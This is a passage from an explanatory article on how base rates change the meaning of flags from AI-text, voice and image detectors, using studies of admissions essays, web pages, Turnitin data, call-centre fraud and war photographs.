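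The underlying disagreement is about what a detector should detect. Karr and colleagues care about who did the thinking, and by that standard, a flag on a refined abstract is unfair to its author. But a detector analyzes only the wording, much of which may come from Gemini in a refined abstract. Isley and colleagues note that GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten. By that definition, most of these flags could be correct. A university that permits rewriting would still be wrong to treat the flags as evidence of cheating.

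Writers worried about being flagged can make it more likely by running their text through a "humanizer", a tool that paraphrases writing to evade detectors. When Saha and colleagues did this to a set of polished human reviews, the share that GPTZero labelled "AI" rose from 3.0% to 65.6%, while Pangram's share rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%. Karr and colleagues used the same company's humanizer on their AI-rewritten abstracts and found that both detectors then flagged fewer than 4%, so a writer can't predict whether the tool will raise or lower the chance of being flagged.

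A "mixed" label increases the risk for people who used no AI, even though it might seem a fair compromise for polished text. Among the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, counting "mixed" as a flag raised Pangram's false positive rate from at most 0.1% to between 1.4% and 2.8%, depending on the year. Under that rule, between 6% and 12% of applicants had at least one flagged essay. Epoch AI also counted "mixed" as an error on human text and found no errors in 495 passages. At a true rate of 2%, that would happen less than once in 10,000 tries, so the applicants' essays must have been harder for Pangram than the work of established authors, or the newer version must have been better.

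Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 19,154 web pages with Pangram, which labeled 283 of them "Possibly AI." The researchers couldn't tell whether the label meant that a person and an AI model had written a page together or that the detector was unsure which of them had written it. They left those pages out of their estimate.

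## How the share of synthetic content changes the meaning of a flag

Testers measure a detector's error rates on one collection of texts, but teachers and editors use it on another, which usually contains a different share of synthetic text. If the collections differ in no other way, a short calculation corrects a score for the new share. A similar calculation lets a university estimate how much synthetic text it receives without knowing the origin of any single essay. In some places, recent estimates are high enough that most of a good detector's flags are correct.

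### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Machine-learning researchers call this situation label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines it as a change in how common each label is while the items under each label keep looking the same. In the paper's hypothetical example, a program learns to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January, an outbreak has made pneumonia more common and the program predicts it in 5% of patients, but an infected lung looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August.

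Under label shift, sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same. If one university's synthetic essays resemble another's, a detector will catch the same share of them at both. But the probability that an essay with a given score is synthetic changes with the base rate. The pneumonia program still assumes August's base rate, so in January it will underestimate the risk whenever an X-ray is unclear.

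The correction is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 98% is odds of 49 to 1. If π₀ is the base rate in the collection on which the developer calibrated the detector, and π₁ is the base rate where someone uses it, then

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

In the earlier example, a detector calibrated on equal numbers of synthetic and human texts gives a score of 98%. The old odds are therefore 49 to 1, and the base-rate odds are 1 to 1. Where 1% of essays are synthetic, the base-rate odds are 1 to 99, so the new odds are 49/99, or about 0.49, which is a probability of about 33%. The table gives the result for other base rates.

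| Base rate where the detector is used | Corrected meaning of a 98% score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 33% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 25% | 94% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 75% | 99% |

The correction also raises scores when synthetic texts are more common than they were in the calibration data. If a developer calibrated a detector on data where 1% of texts were synthetic, then in a setting where half are synthetic, a score of 33% would correspond to a 98% probability that the text is synthetic.

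Some changes in the mix of texts need no correction. Suppose a university starts assigning more lab reports and fewer essays, but a text with any given wording is as likely to be synthetic as before. Lipton and colleagues call this covariate shift, and the original 98% would still be right. If more students instead use ChatGPT for the same assignments, label shift is the better description.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

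To correct a score, the university needs its own base rate, which nobody observes directly. It can observe the share of essays that the detector flags. That share consists of right flags and wrong flags:

flag share = πs + (1 − π)f.

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (flag share − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 to correct estimates of how common a disease is when the test for it makes errors. If a detector flags 3% of essays, with a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the estimated base rate is 0.02/0.89, or about 2.2%. If the false positive rate is really 3%, the estimate is zero, because false positives alone would account for all the flags.

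| Assumed error rates | Estimated base rate if 3% are flagged | Estimated base rate if 60% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| f = 1%, s = 90% | 2.2% | 66% |
| f = 3%, s = 90% | 0% | 66% |
| f = 1%, s = 70% | 2.9% | 86% |

When few items are synthetic, the estimate depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, and an error of two percentage points in that rate can reduce it to zero. The same error hardly matters when most items are synthetic, but a mistake about sensitivity can then move the estimate by 20 points. The estimate can also be negative, which means that the assumed false positive rate is too high for this population or that the sample is too small.

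A detector can be good enough to estimate a base rate but too unreliable to judge a single essay. Lipton and colleagues prove that these estimates approach the true value as the samples grow, even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. With two labels, the main requirement is that the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f differ. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, and flags 24% of a large batch of essays. The formula gives a base rate of (0.24 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20), or 10%. That estimate can be accurate even though three in four flags are wrong.

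The correction has already mattered in a policy dispute. In October 2025, arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before or alongside formal publication, stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing a surge in AI-generated ones. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked this claim with Pangram and with Alpha, a method that estimates the share of AI text in a group of papers from the adjectives they contain. On computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, Pangram found no AI text, but Alpha gave 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers. Almost no one was using AI to write either kind of paper then, so taking Alpha's figures at face value would wrongly suggest that AI was writing reviews at about seven times the rate of other papers.

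Elazar and Antoniak used the pre-ChatGPT figures as false positive rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula. After the correction, the Alpha estimate of the AI-generated share between 2023 and 2025 was still higher for review papers (21.4%) than for others (14.0%), so arXiv was right about the share. But there are far more non-review papers, and the researchers estimate that these included almost six times as many AI-generated papers as the reviews did.

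### A quarter of web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, published in October 2026, is the largest study to correct for detector errors. Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted pages that an AI model had written or edited, a broader category than synthetic content. They ran a free version of Pangram on every page, and Binoculars, which relies on perplexity, on the pages with English text.

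The free Pangram model's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of human text in standard test collections. In the 30 web snapshots from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. Early machine text is an unlikely explanation, because the commercial Pangram 4 flagged none of the 1,593 pages that the free model flagged in a sample of 20,100 old pages.

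An uncorrected count could therefore be badly wrong. Suppose the free model flags 30% of bilingual pages in a later snapshot, and its sensitivity is 72.5%, the figure the researchers measured for fully AI-written English text. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a base rate of 41% using the 1% false positive rate from the test collections, but only 3% using the 28.5% rate measured on real pages.

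The researchers' statistical model applies the same idea separately to pages grouped by language, length and type of site, and its results include the uncertainty about error rates. They found that the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

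The share of synthetic content varies a good deal across the web. The researchers ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. The share was 11.6% in the most central group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% in the least central group, mainly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It was 29.5% on .com addresses but only about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses.

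The study's 95% interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow. Binoculars was almost useless on these pages. Its estimated s − f, the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, was between −0.06 and 0.04 depending on the kind of page, so the result comes almost entirely from the free Pangram model. The statistical model also estimates that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages contained AI text in 2019, depending on how central the site was, when the true share must have been close to zero. An error of a few percentage points could easily account for all of the 2019 estimate, but it would still leave AI text on roughly a fifth to a quarter of pages today.

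At today's level, sensitivity is the more important source of error. The researchers excluded one test collection because Pangram's developers had trained the free model on part of it. Including it would have raised the measured sensitivity from 72.5% to 89.9% and made their estimate of AI text about a fifth too low. For pages without English, they had to use a sensitivity of 36.3%, measured on text from AI models of around 2023. They estimate that 17.0% of these pages contain AI text, compared with 32.8% of English-only pages. The 17.0% estimate is too high if the detector catches newer AI text more easily.

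### Applicants and students

In the admissions data from the American public policy program, the share of applicants with at least one AI-written essay rose from 21.8% in 2023 to 45.1% in 2024 and 56.1% in 2025. Isley and colleagues note that all of these applicants had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. The 2025 share was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones.

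GPTZero's strict rule flagged 1.4% of the program's applicants in 2022, before they could easily have used ChatGPT, and 56.1% in 2025. These figures are not corrected for errors, but correcting for false positives would change little. If GPTZero still wrongly flags at most 1.4% of applicants, then at most 2.5% of those it flagged in 2025 had submitted no AI-written essay. The same rule, applied to the same program, therefore went from producing almost only wrong flags in 2022 to almost only right ones in 2025.

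The choice of detector and label matters more. Pangram's strict label puts the share of applicants for 2025 at 45.9%, while GPTZero's loosest rule puts it at 75.6%. Isley and colleagues consider their own estimate of 56.1% conservative, because they count only essays that AI mainly wrote and the detectors probably miss some of those.

For ordinary coursework, the largest figures come from Turnitin. Its July press release, *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026), covers submissions between October 2025 and April 2026. Of 3.1 million submissions from Australian universities and colleges, 10.2% scored above 80% AI. The share was 9.8% in the United Kingdom and 19.4% in the United States. In secondary schools, it was between 5% and 6% in all three countries.

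The 10.2% is the share of documents flagged, and the base rate could be a little higher or lower. In 2023, Turnitin reported a false positive rate of less than 1% for documents above its 20% mark. If that still holds, the rate at the stricter 80% mark must also be below 1%. With a false positive rate between 0% and 1% and a sensitivity between 80% and 90%, the Rogan–Gladen formula puts the Australian base rate between about 10% and 13%. At most one in ten of the Australian flags would then be wrong, compared with about one in 19 in American higher education and up to one in five in secondary schools. These limits all depend on Turnitin's own figure for its false positive rate.

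Using the same data, Jha (2026) reports in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* that 53.6% of the Australian submissions contained some AI writing. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) gives figures of about half for American higher education and 29.8% for schools. Amara Atif of the University of Technology Sydney and her co-author Jha warn that a high score could reflect AI use that the student disclosed. For an instructor who wants to know how many essays AI mainly wrote, the 10.2% is a much better starting point than the 53.6%.

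Turnitin (2026) reports that the share of submissions its detector rated more than 80% AI-written rose from about 3% in 2023 to about 15% in the months after October 2025. The two figures come from different versions of the detector, so better detection could explain part of the rise. It could explain all of the rise only if the original version missed more than three-quarters of the AI-written essays that the latest one catches.

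### When most flags are right

At a base rate of 10%, close to the Australian figure, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate produces flags that are correct about 95% of the time. If the false positive rate is 5%, about 67% of its flags are correct. The table gives the results for other base rates.

| Base rate | Share of flags that are right, f = 0.5% | Share of flags that are right, f = 5% |
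|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 15% |
| 5% | 90% | 49% |
| 10% | 95% | 67% |
| 20% | 98% | 82% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

Most flags are wrong only if the base rate is below f/(s + f), where f is the false positive rate and s is the sensitivity. This threshold is about 5.3% for the detector with a 5% false positive rate and about 0.55% for the better one. A base rate of 20% is plausible for take-home essays at a typical American university, so the familiar claim that most flags are wrong does not hold there unless the detector is very bad at recognising that kind of writing.

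The claim still holds in other classrooms. If students type their essays in a supervised room and only 1 in 1,000 uses AI, about 85% of even the better detector's flags will be wrong. The claim can also hold where synthetic essays are fairly common but the detector has a high false positive rate, as free detectors do on Kazakh text.

### Which population supplies the base rate

An editor with a flagged newspaper article could choose among several base rates. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as AI-generated or mixed. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000. In a comparison of three national newspapers, it was 0.7% for news and 4.5% for opinion pieces.

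With these shares as base rates, a flag from the better detector in the table above is right about 95% of the time for all newspapers, about 89% for opinion pieces in the national papers, and about 56% for news articles in the national papers. An editor at a national paper who used the average for all newspapers would be far too confident in a flag on a news article.

The narrowest group's base rate is often the hardest to measure, so that group isn't always the best choice. Russell and colleagues report raw flag shares and cite an independent estimate of 0.08% for Pangram's false positive rate. At that rate, wrong flags would make up less than 1% of flags in the full collection but about 11% of flags on national news. If the true false positive rate for national news were 0.7%, those papers might contain no AI-written news.

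The date of a text can matter as much as its source. The 24% figure for web pages covers the whole August 2026 snapshot, including pages that people wrote many years ago. An earlier study cited by Visokay and colleagues found AI text in about 35% of newly archived English-language pages by mid-2025. For a page that demonstrably existed in 2019, the base rate is close to zero, and a flag is almost certainly a mistake.

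How people select texts for checking also changes the base rate. Many instructors run a detector only on essays that already seem suspicious. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Of the essays that the officers thought were more likely AI than human, 67.8% were AI-written by that standard. Since the sample was evenly split, suspicion roughly doubled the odds that an essay was AI-written. If 10% of all essays are synthetic, doubling the odds raises the base rate to about 19% among the suspicious ones. The detector with a 5% false positive rate would then be right in about 81% of its flags instead of 67%.

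This gain is real only if the reader and the detector make different mistakes. If the same smooth, conventional prose misleads both, the detector will flag more than 5% of the human essays that seemed suspicious, and the flag will add less evidence than the calculation suggests.

Isley and colleagues also found that AI use was more common among younger applicants and mostly unrelated to test scores or undergraduate major. One could use such findings, or the gap between international and domestic applicants, to choose an even narrower base rate, but whether it is fair to judge an applicant by a group's average is a separate question.

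### When detection deters

A university that announces it will screen essays may persuade some students to stop submitting AI text. If it does, a larger share of the essays it flags will be human-written.

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are synthetic, and uses a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 900 synthetic essays and 90 human ones, so 91% of its flags are right. Now suppose the students behind 900 of the synthetic essays write their own instead. The detector flags 90 of the remaining 100 synthetic essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 48% of its flags are right.

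The policy has worked very well, since 900 more essays are now the students' own. But slightly more than half of the flags that reach the hearing board are now wrong. For 91% of flags to be correct again, the university would need to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

The students who keep using AI may also be the best at hiding it. If the detector catches only half of the remaining synthetic essays, it flags 50 of them alongside the 99 human ones, and about two in three flags are wrong. Staff who notice this may start to ignore the flags, and students may then go back to using AI. The base rate therefore depends partly on how the university uses the detector, and an estimate made before a new policy can make later flags look more reliable than they are.

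There is little direct evidence of how strongly detectors deter AI use. The public policy program banned AI but did not run essays through a detector, and a majority of its applicants used AI anyway. This suggests that a signed promise alone deters few people, but it doesn't show what effect screening would have had.

### When writing itself changes

All these corrections assume that neither synthetic nor human writing changes over time. Schnell doubts this, and describes human and AI writing as "two moving families". Companies replace their models, and people change how they write as they get used to AI tools.

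A new AI model can change a detector's sensitivity, and flag counts alone can't distinguish this from a change in the base rate. Suppose a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 10% of essays one year and 13% the next. If its sensitivity was 70% in both years, the base rate rose from about 13% to 17%. But if its sensitivity rose from 70% to 93%, perhaps because students switched to a model with a more recognisable style, the base rate didn't change.

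Visokay and colleagues face the same problem with web pages. Their model allows both error rates to shift once after 2021, but they acknowledge that they can separate a shift in sensitivity from a real change in AI use only by assuming that sensitivity stayed fairly close to its value on the test collections. They also had to account for page length. Pages of 300 words or more grew from 49% to 54% of the total over the study period, and because detectors work better on longer texts, the share of pages flagged would have risen somewhat even with no change in AI use.

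Changes in human writing are harder to notice because they don't appear in control text from before ChatGPT. If people pick up phrases from the AI text they read, the false positive rate on new human writing could rise from 1% to 3% while the rate on old writing stays at 1%. Where AI text is common, this would barely affect the estimated base rate. But an honest writer's risk of being flagged would triple, whatever the base rate.

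Researchers can look for such changes by comparing two detectors. The corrected estimates should agree if label shift holds and both sets of error rates are right, but they differ for computer science reviews on arXiv. Between 2023 and 2025, Alpha's corrected estimate rose from 12.9% to 28.2%, while Pangram's rose from 7.4% to 43.3%. The two methods measure slightly different things, and Elazar and Antoniak counted even Pangram's "Possibly AI" label as AI. But the gap could also have grown because newer models use fewer of the adjectives that Alpha relies on.

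The detectors disagree in a similar way about the admissions essays. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of essays that GPTZero labelled either "AI" or "mixed", at any confidence, rose from 45.4% to 53.7%. Pangram's share for the same two labels fell from 40.7% to 34.5%. Both detectors show an increase with the strict labels. So essays written mainly by AI almost certainly became more common, but it is unclear whether lighter AI use rose or fell.

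A university could check for changes in human writing by collecting new essays that students write under supervision, without access to AI. Running the detector on these essays would show how often it flags human writing today. The essays would be an imperfect substitute for coursework, since students write them faster and revise them less.

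## Images, audio and video

AI-written student essays are now common enough that flags on essays are often right. Synthetic voices on the telephone are still rare, with published estimates of about 1% or less for calls to companies' contact centres. Developers train and test voice detectors on datasets that are mostly synthetic speech, so a detector can do very well on those datasets even if most of its flags on real calls are wrong.

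### Test collections made mostly of fakes

In *SoK*, Layton, Tucker and colleagues (2024) compared datasets of synthetic images, audio and video, usually called deepfakes, with 15 datasets for detecting attacks in computer network traffic. In nine of the 15, attacks made up a quarter or less of the test data. Deepfake datasets tend to contain mostly fakes. The 23 speech datasets suggest a base rate of 88%, and about 97% of the test recordings are fake in ASVspoof 2021, part of a series of competitions in detecting synthetic speech. Layton and colleagues write that such datasets seem to ask people to find a few real items among many fakes.

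The imbalance arises because a developer can generate many fakes from one genuine recording, and it has persisted. SpeechFake, a multilingual collection from 2025, has 788,227 fake recordings and 117,841 genuine ones in its test lists, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a detector company's paper. *OPENFAKE* (Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) lists an image collection with more than a million fakes and only 1,500 genuine items. The paper's own dataset is an exception, with about three genuine images for every synthetic one.

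Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of fakes but also flags 26.9% of genuine recordings. On a test set that is 97% fake, about 99% of its flags are right. If only 1% of recordings are fake, fewer than 4% of its flags are right. Even a program that labels every recording fake would be 97% accurate on the 97% fake test set. One free detector did this in the *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, run by Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, and scored only 50% because half of the clips were genuine.

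Training on mostly fake data can also raise the false positive rate itself. Layton and colleagues trained the RawNet2 detector on the usual mix of 90% fake and 10% genuine speech, and it flagged 54.4% of almost 150,000 genuine recordings as fake. After they retrained it with enough added genuine speech to make up 75% of the training data, it flagged 0.09%. The improvement would probably be smaller on other recordings, because the added speech came from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings that also supplied part of the test. The retrained detectors also caught fewer fakes in the ASVspoof test set.

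### Equal error rate

About 90% of the speech datasets that Layton and colleagues surveyed use the equal error rate, and about half use no other metric. A tester finds this rate by adjusting the detector's threshold until the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags equals the share of fakes it misses. If both shares are 4%, the equal error rate is 4%.

The equal error rate is based on two error rates that the tester calculates separately, one for real content and one for fakes, so a test set that is 97% fake doesn't inflate the result as it would inflate accuracy. But for the same reason, the equal error rate doesn't reflect how rare fakes are. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, half of the flags are right only if the base rate is as high as the equal error rate. If the equal error rate is 4% and 1 call in 1,000 is fake, only about 2% of the flags will be right.

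A user may not get the 4%, because finding the threshold that gives it requires labelled recordings, and detectors usually run at a different one. Layton and colleagues tested two detectors with similar equal error rates, 22.9% and 25.5%. At their default thresholds, the first flagged 41.7% of genuine speech as fake and caught about 95% of fakes, while the second flagged 8.8% and caught about 44%.

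Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a detector on a new collection without changing its threshold. The detector had an equal error rate of 0.21% on the ASVspoof 2019 data. With the threshold from that test, it flagged 78.7% of the genuine speech in In-the-Wild, a collection of 31,779 recordings, and missed only 0.3% of the fakes. The equal error rate on In-the-Wild was 11.2%, which would make the detector seem mediocre but usable. That rate is much lower than the 78.7% false alarm rate because it is calculated with the best threshold for the new recordings, which someone would first have to find.

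Zhou and Wang tried to correct the threshold without labels. One method treated the most suspicious-scoring quarter of recordings as fake and the least suspicious quarter as genuine, then placed the threshold between them. This cut the share of genuine speech flagged as fake from 78.7% to 47.3%. But the method assumes a base rate, and it failed badly on another collection where that assumption was wrong. That collection was 96% fake, so both quarters consisted mostly of fakes, and the adjusted detector accepted every recording as genuine.

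### The call centre

Layton and colleagues imagine a call centre that picks the detector with the best equal error rate on ASVspoof 2021. In their own test, this detector had an equal error rate of 4.14%, a sensitivity of 99.9% and a false positive rate of 26.9% at its default threshold. The centre receives 4,400 calls a month, and staff check every flagged call by hand. The researchers assume that 1 call in 1,074 is fake, based on industry figures on telephone fraud.

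1. Of the 4,400 calls, about 4 are fake and 4,396 are genuine.
2. The detector flags 99.9% of the fake calls, which is all 4.
3. It also flags 26.9% of the genuine calls, or about 1,182.
4. Only 4 of the 1,186 flags are right, or 0.34%.

The paper rounds this to 0.3% and so reports that 1 in 333 flagged calls is fake. Without the rounding, the figure is 1 in 297.

A much less accurate detector, with an equal error rate of 25.5%, does slightly better by this measure. It finds 2 of the 4 fake calls and wrongly flags about 387 genuine ones, so about 1 flag in 200 is right. (The paper prints 38 wrong flags, but the detector's 8.8% false positive rate gives 387.) Staff have a third as many calls to check, but the detector misses half of the fakes.

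The default threshold accounts for much of the 1-in-333 result. At the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are both 4.14%, the top-ranked detector would wrongly flag about 182 calls, and about 1 flag in 50 would be right. Layton and colleagues show the same effect with RawNet2. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 cut the false positive rate from 36.2% to 0.99% and the sensitivity from 95.9% to 53%, and increased the positive predictive value from 0.26% to 4.9%. A sensible threshold therefore helps a great deal, but most flags from the detectors of 2024 would still have been wrong.

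### Newer figures for voices

Pindrop, which sells voice security to contact centres, ran its detector on 130 million calls. Its *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) reports that synthetic voices made up 0.33% of calls in the last quarter of 2024. A November 2025 press release on Business Wire gives a later Pindrop figure of 1 in 106 calls, but this figure is for "non-live" voices, which may include replayed recordings. Neither figure is a fraud rate, because some callers use synthetic voices for legitimate reasons.

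Pindrop counted these calls with its own detector, so the total may include genuine calls flagged by mistake. If the detector wrongly flags 0.2% of genuine calls, the true share for 2024 would be only about 0.13%.

The Podonos benchmark tests detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half genuine and half from about 25 voice generators. Podonos keeps the labels private and scores every detector at its default threshold. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the 29 October results for 28 detectors. The commercial detectors flagged between 0.1% and 53.7% of the genuine clips. The number of detectors with at least 95% accuracy rose from two in May to 13 in October. The table applies some of these error rates to contact-centre calls and includes the 2024 detector for comparison.

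| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Right flags if 1 call in 1,074 is fake | Right flags if 0.33% are fake | Right flags if 1 in 106 is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked detector in Layton and colleagues | 99.9% | 26.9% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Pindrop | 96.3% | 6.2% | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (free) | 41.4% | 0.4% | 9% | 26% | 50% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 99.6% | 0.7% | 12% | 32% | 58% |
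| Neural Defend ARCAS | 100% | 0.1% | 48% | 77% | 90% |

On the balanced clips, Pindrop's detector was 95% accurate and the free detector, NII AntiDeepfake, was 70% accurate. NII AntiDeepfake misses most fakes, but when fakes are rare, its flags would be much more likely to be right than Pindrop's because it seldom flags a genuine voice.

The table probably overstates how often Pindrop's detector wrongly flags calls. The detector flagged only 0.33% of real calls, so it can't have wrongly flagged 6.2% of them. A whole call offers more evidence than a five-second clip, and the company may use a stricter threshold for its customers.

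The table probably overstates how well ARCAS would perform. The detector wrongly flagged two or three of the 2,262 genuine clips, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.34%. On SpeechFake it flagged 0.42% of genuine speech, and at that rate only about 18% of its flags would be correct in the 1-in-1,074 scenario. The genuine Podonos clips also come from three well-known public collections, which developers may have used for training. Neural Defend ran the detector itself and submitted the answers for scoring. Podonos has made versions of the clips that imitate telephone lines, but nobody has published a detector's results on them.

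Even so, the best voice detectors are now far better than the one behind the 1-in-333 figure, and a contact centre can use them sensibly if a flag has mild consequences. With the Resemble detector's error rates and the original base rate, the centre would check about 35 calls a month to find 4 fakes, and the other 31 callers, who are genuine customers, might have to answer an extra security question. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) recommends this kind of use, in which a flag leads to a second check and isn't the sole basis for approving or blocking a payment.

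The second check must use something other than the sound of the voice, because people misjudge voices too. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners correctly classified only 21 of 32 genuine Czech sentences and 47 of 72 synthetic English sentences from a 2024 ElevenLabs voice generator.

### Fifteen photographs from the Iran war

Base rates for pictures vary more than those for calls. Livernoche and colleagues checked over 2,000 randomly sampled images from social media around the 2025 Canadian election and found 163 deepfakes, or about 8%. They may have missed some, since participants in their survey recognised only about half of the images from Google's Imagen 3 generator.

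NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five AI image detectors on 15 authentic images of the war between the United States and Iran and two AI-edited versions of each (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). The authentic images came from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. NewsGuard ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted any score of 50% or more as a flag.

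| Detector | Authentic images flagged | Lightly edited images flagged | Heavily edited images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

(For Hive's last figure, the audit gives both "nine" and 73.33%, which would be 11.)

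ScamAI wrongly flagged six of the 15 photographs, which is enough to show that it had a serious problem with this kind of picture, although its true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. Hive and Sightengine each flagged none, but with only 15 photographs the audit can't rule out a false positive rate as high as about 18% for either of them (the 95% upper bound).

At a base rate of 8%, as in the Canadian sample, about 15% of ScamAI's flags and about 57% of AI or Not's would be correct. For Sightengine, the share could be anywhere from 14%, if its false positive rate is 18%, to 100%, if that rate is zero.

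Hive did flag a genuine recording outside the audit. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Users on X shared a Hive result giving a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and some claimed this proved he was dead. Blachez and colleagues report that comparisons with other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was genuine. They suspect that a filter or light edit had blurred the background.

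Lightly edited photographs pose the same problem as human writing that an AI model has polished. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that the company intends to flag a real image if an AI filter has altered it. By that definition, its 14 flags on lightly edited photographs were correct. But a reader who sees "AI-generated" on a picture of a bombed street is likely to conclude that the bombing didn't happen.

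### Why genuine pictures are flagged

Detectors look for small regularities that image generators leave in the pixels. Compression and resizing change those pixels, and most pictures people see online have gone through both. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that both are causes of error, along with unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said news images from conflict zones often combine several of these.

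The genuine images in laboratory collections usually look quite different from images that circulate on social media. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 232 images and 173 videos that circulated on social media as political deepfakes or that people had accused of being deepfakes. Most of the images had a resolution of 720p or 480p. By contrast, one standard source of genuine faces for training detectors consists of sharp, uncompressed portraits. A detector trained on them may learn to treat high quality as a sign of authenticity.

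On the circulated images, the best detector from a university or government had an AUC of 74.78%, and the best result for video was 73.67%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so guessing would give 50%. Paid products generally did better than these detectors. The genuine items in this collection include pictures that people had already mistaken for fakes, so they are probably harder to classify than ordinary photographs.

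Livernoche and colleagues found even worse results for some older detectors. One classified none of the genuine photographs in their survey as real and another classified 48% as real, compared with 72% for human participants. But a fairly small model trained on their own dataset, which includes images from recent generators and genuine web images with their compression intact, classified every image in the survey correctly. On pictures collected from social media, it reached an F1 score of 0.86, against 0.08 and 0.26 for the same model trained on two older datasets. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and it is 0.86 when both are 86%. Better training data can therefore remove much of the problem, although a positive predictive value measured on one mix of pictures won't hold for another.

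Detectors also struggle with unfamiliar recordings. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a service that passes suspected deepfakes from journalists to forensic experts. *TRIED*, by WITNESS staff members anlen and Wojciak, describes a walkie-talkie recording from the civil war in Sudan that the experts' detectors could not classify, because radio speech occupies different frequencies from the speech in their training data. In another case, loud music obscured the evidence in a clip said to feature the president of Georgia. The detectors worked well on a deepfake of a former Ukrainian presidential adviser, who appeared to speak straight to the camera with clear sound and no background noise.

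People make the same kind of mistake without software. Saeed Ismail, a displaced 22-year-old in Gaza, was raising money online when Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, point out that mass-produced textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration. The accusers treated garbled text as a sign of AI without considering how often it appears on real blankets.

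### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later verification confirmed it was authentic.

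Citing a report in The Guardian, Gavilan writes in *This Is Why We Still Can't Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* that AI tools also called images of the graves fake. Gavilan doesn't name the tools, and they may have been general chatbots rather than detectors, so we can't use the case to estimate any detector's false positive rate. It does show the harm a wrong answer can do.

A wrongly flagged war photograph can harm the photographer's reputation, much as a wrongly flagged essay harms the student who wrote it, but it can also discredit the people in the picture and remove true evidence of how they died. Alimardani and Rigot write that the victims of the strike had to prove that their deaths and grief were real. Many Iranians had reason to distrust their government's pictures, and the accusations against this one began without any detector. A result like Hive's 96.9% gives such an accusation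 a precise number that looks like independent proof.

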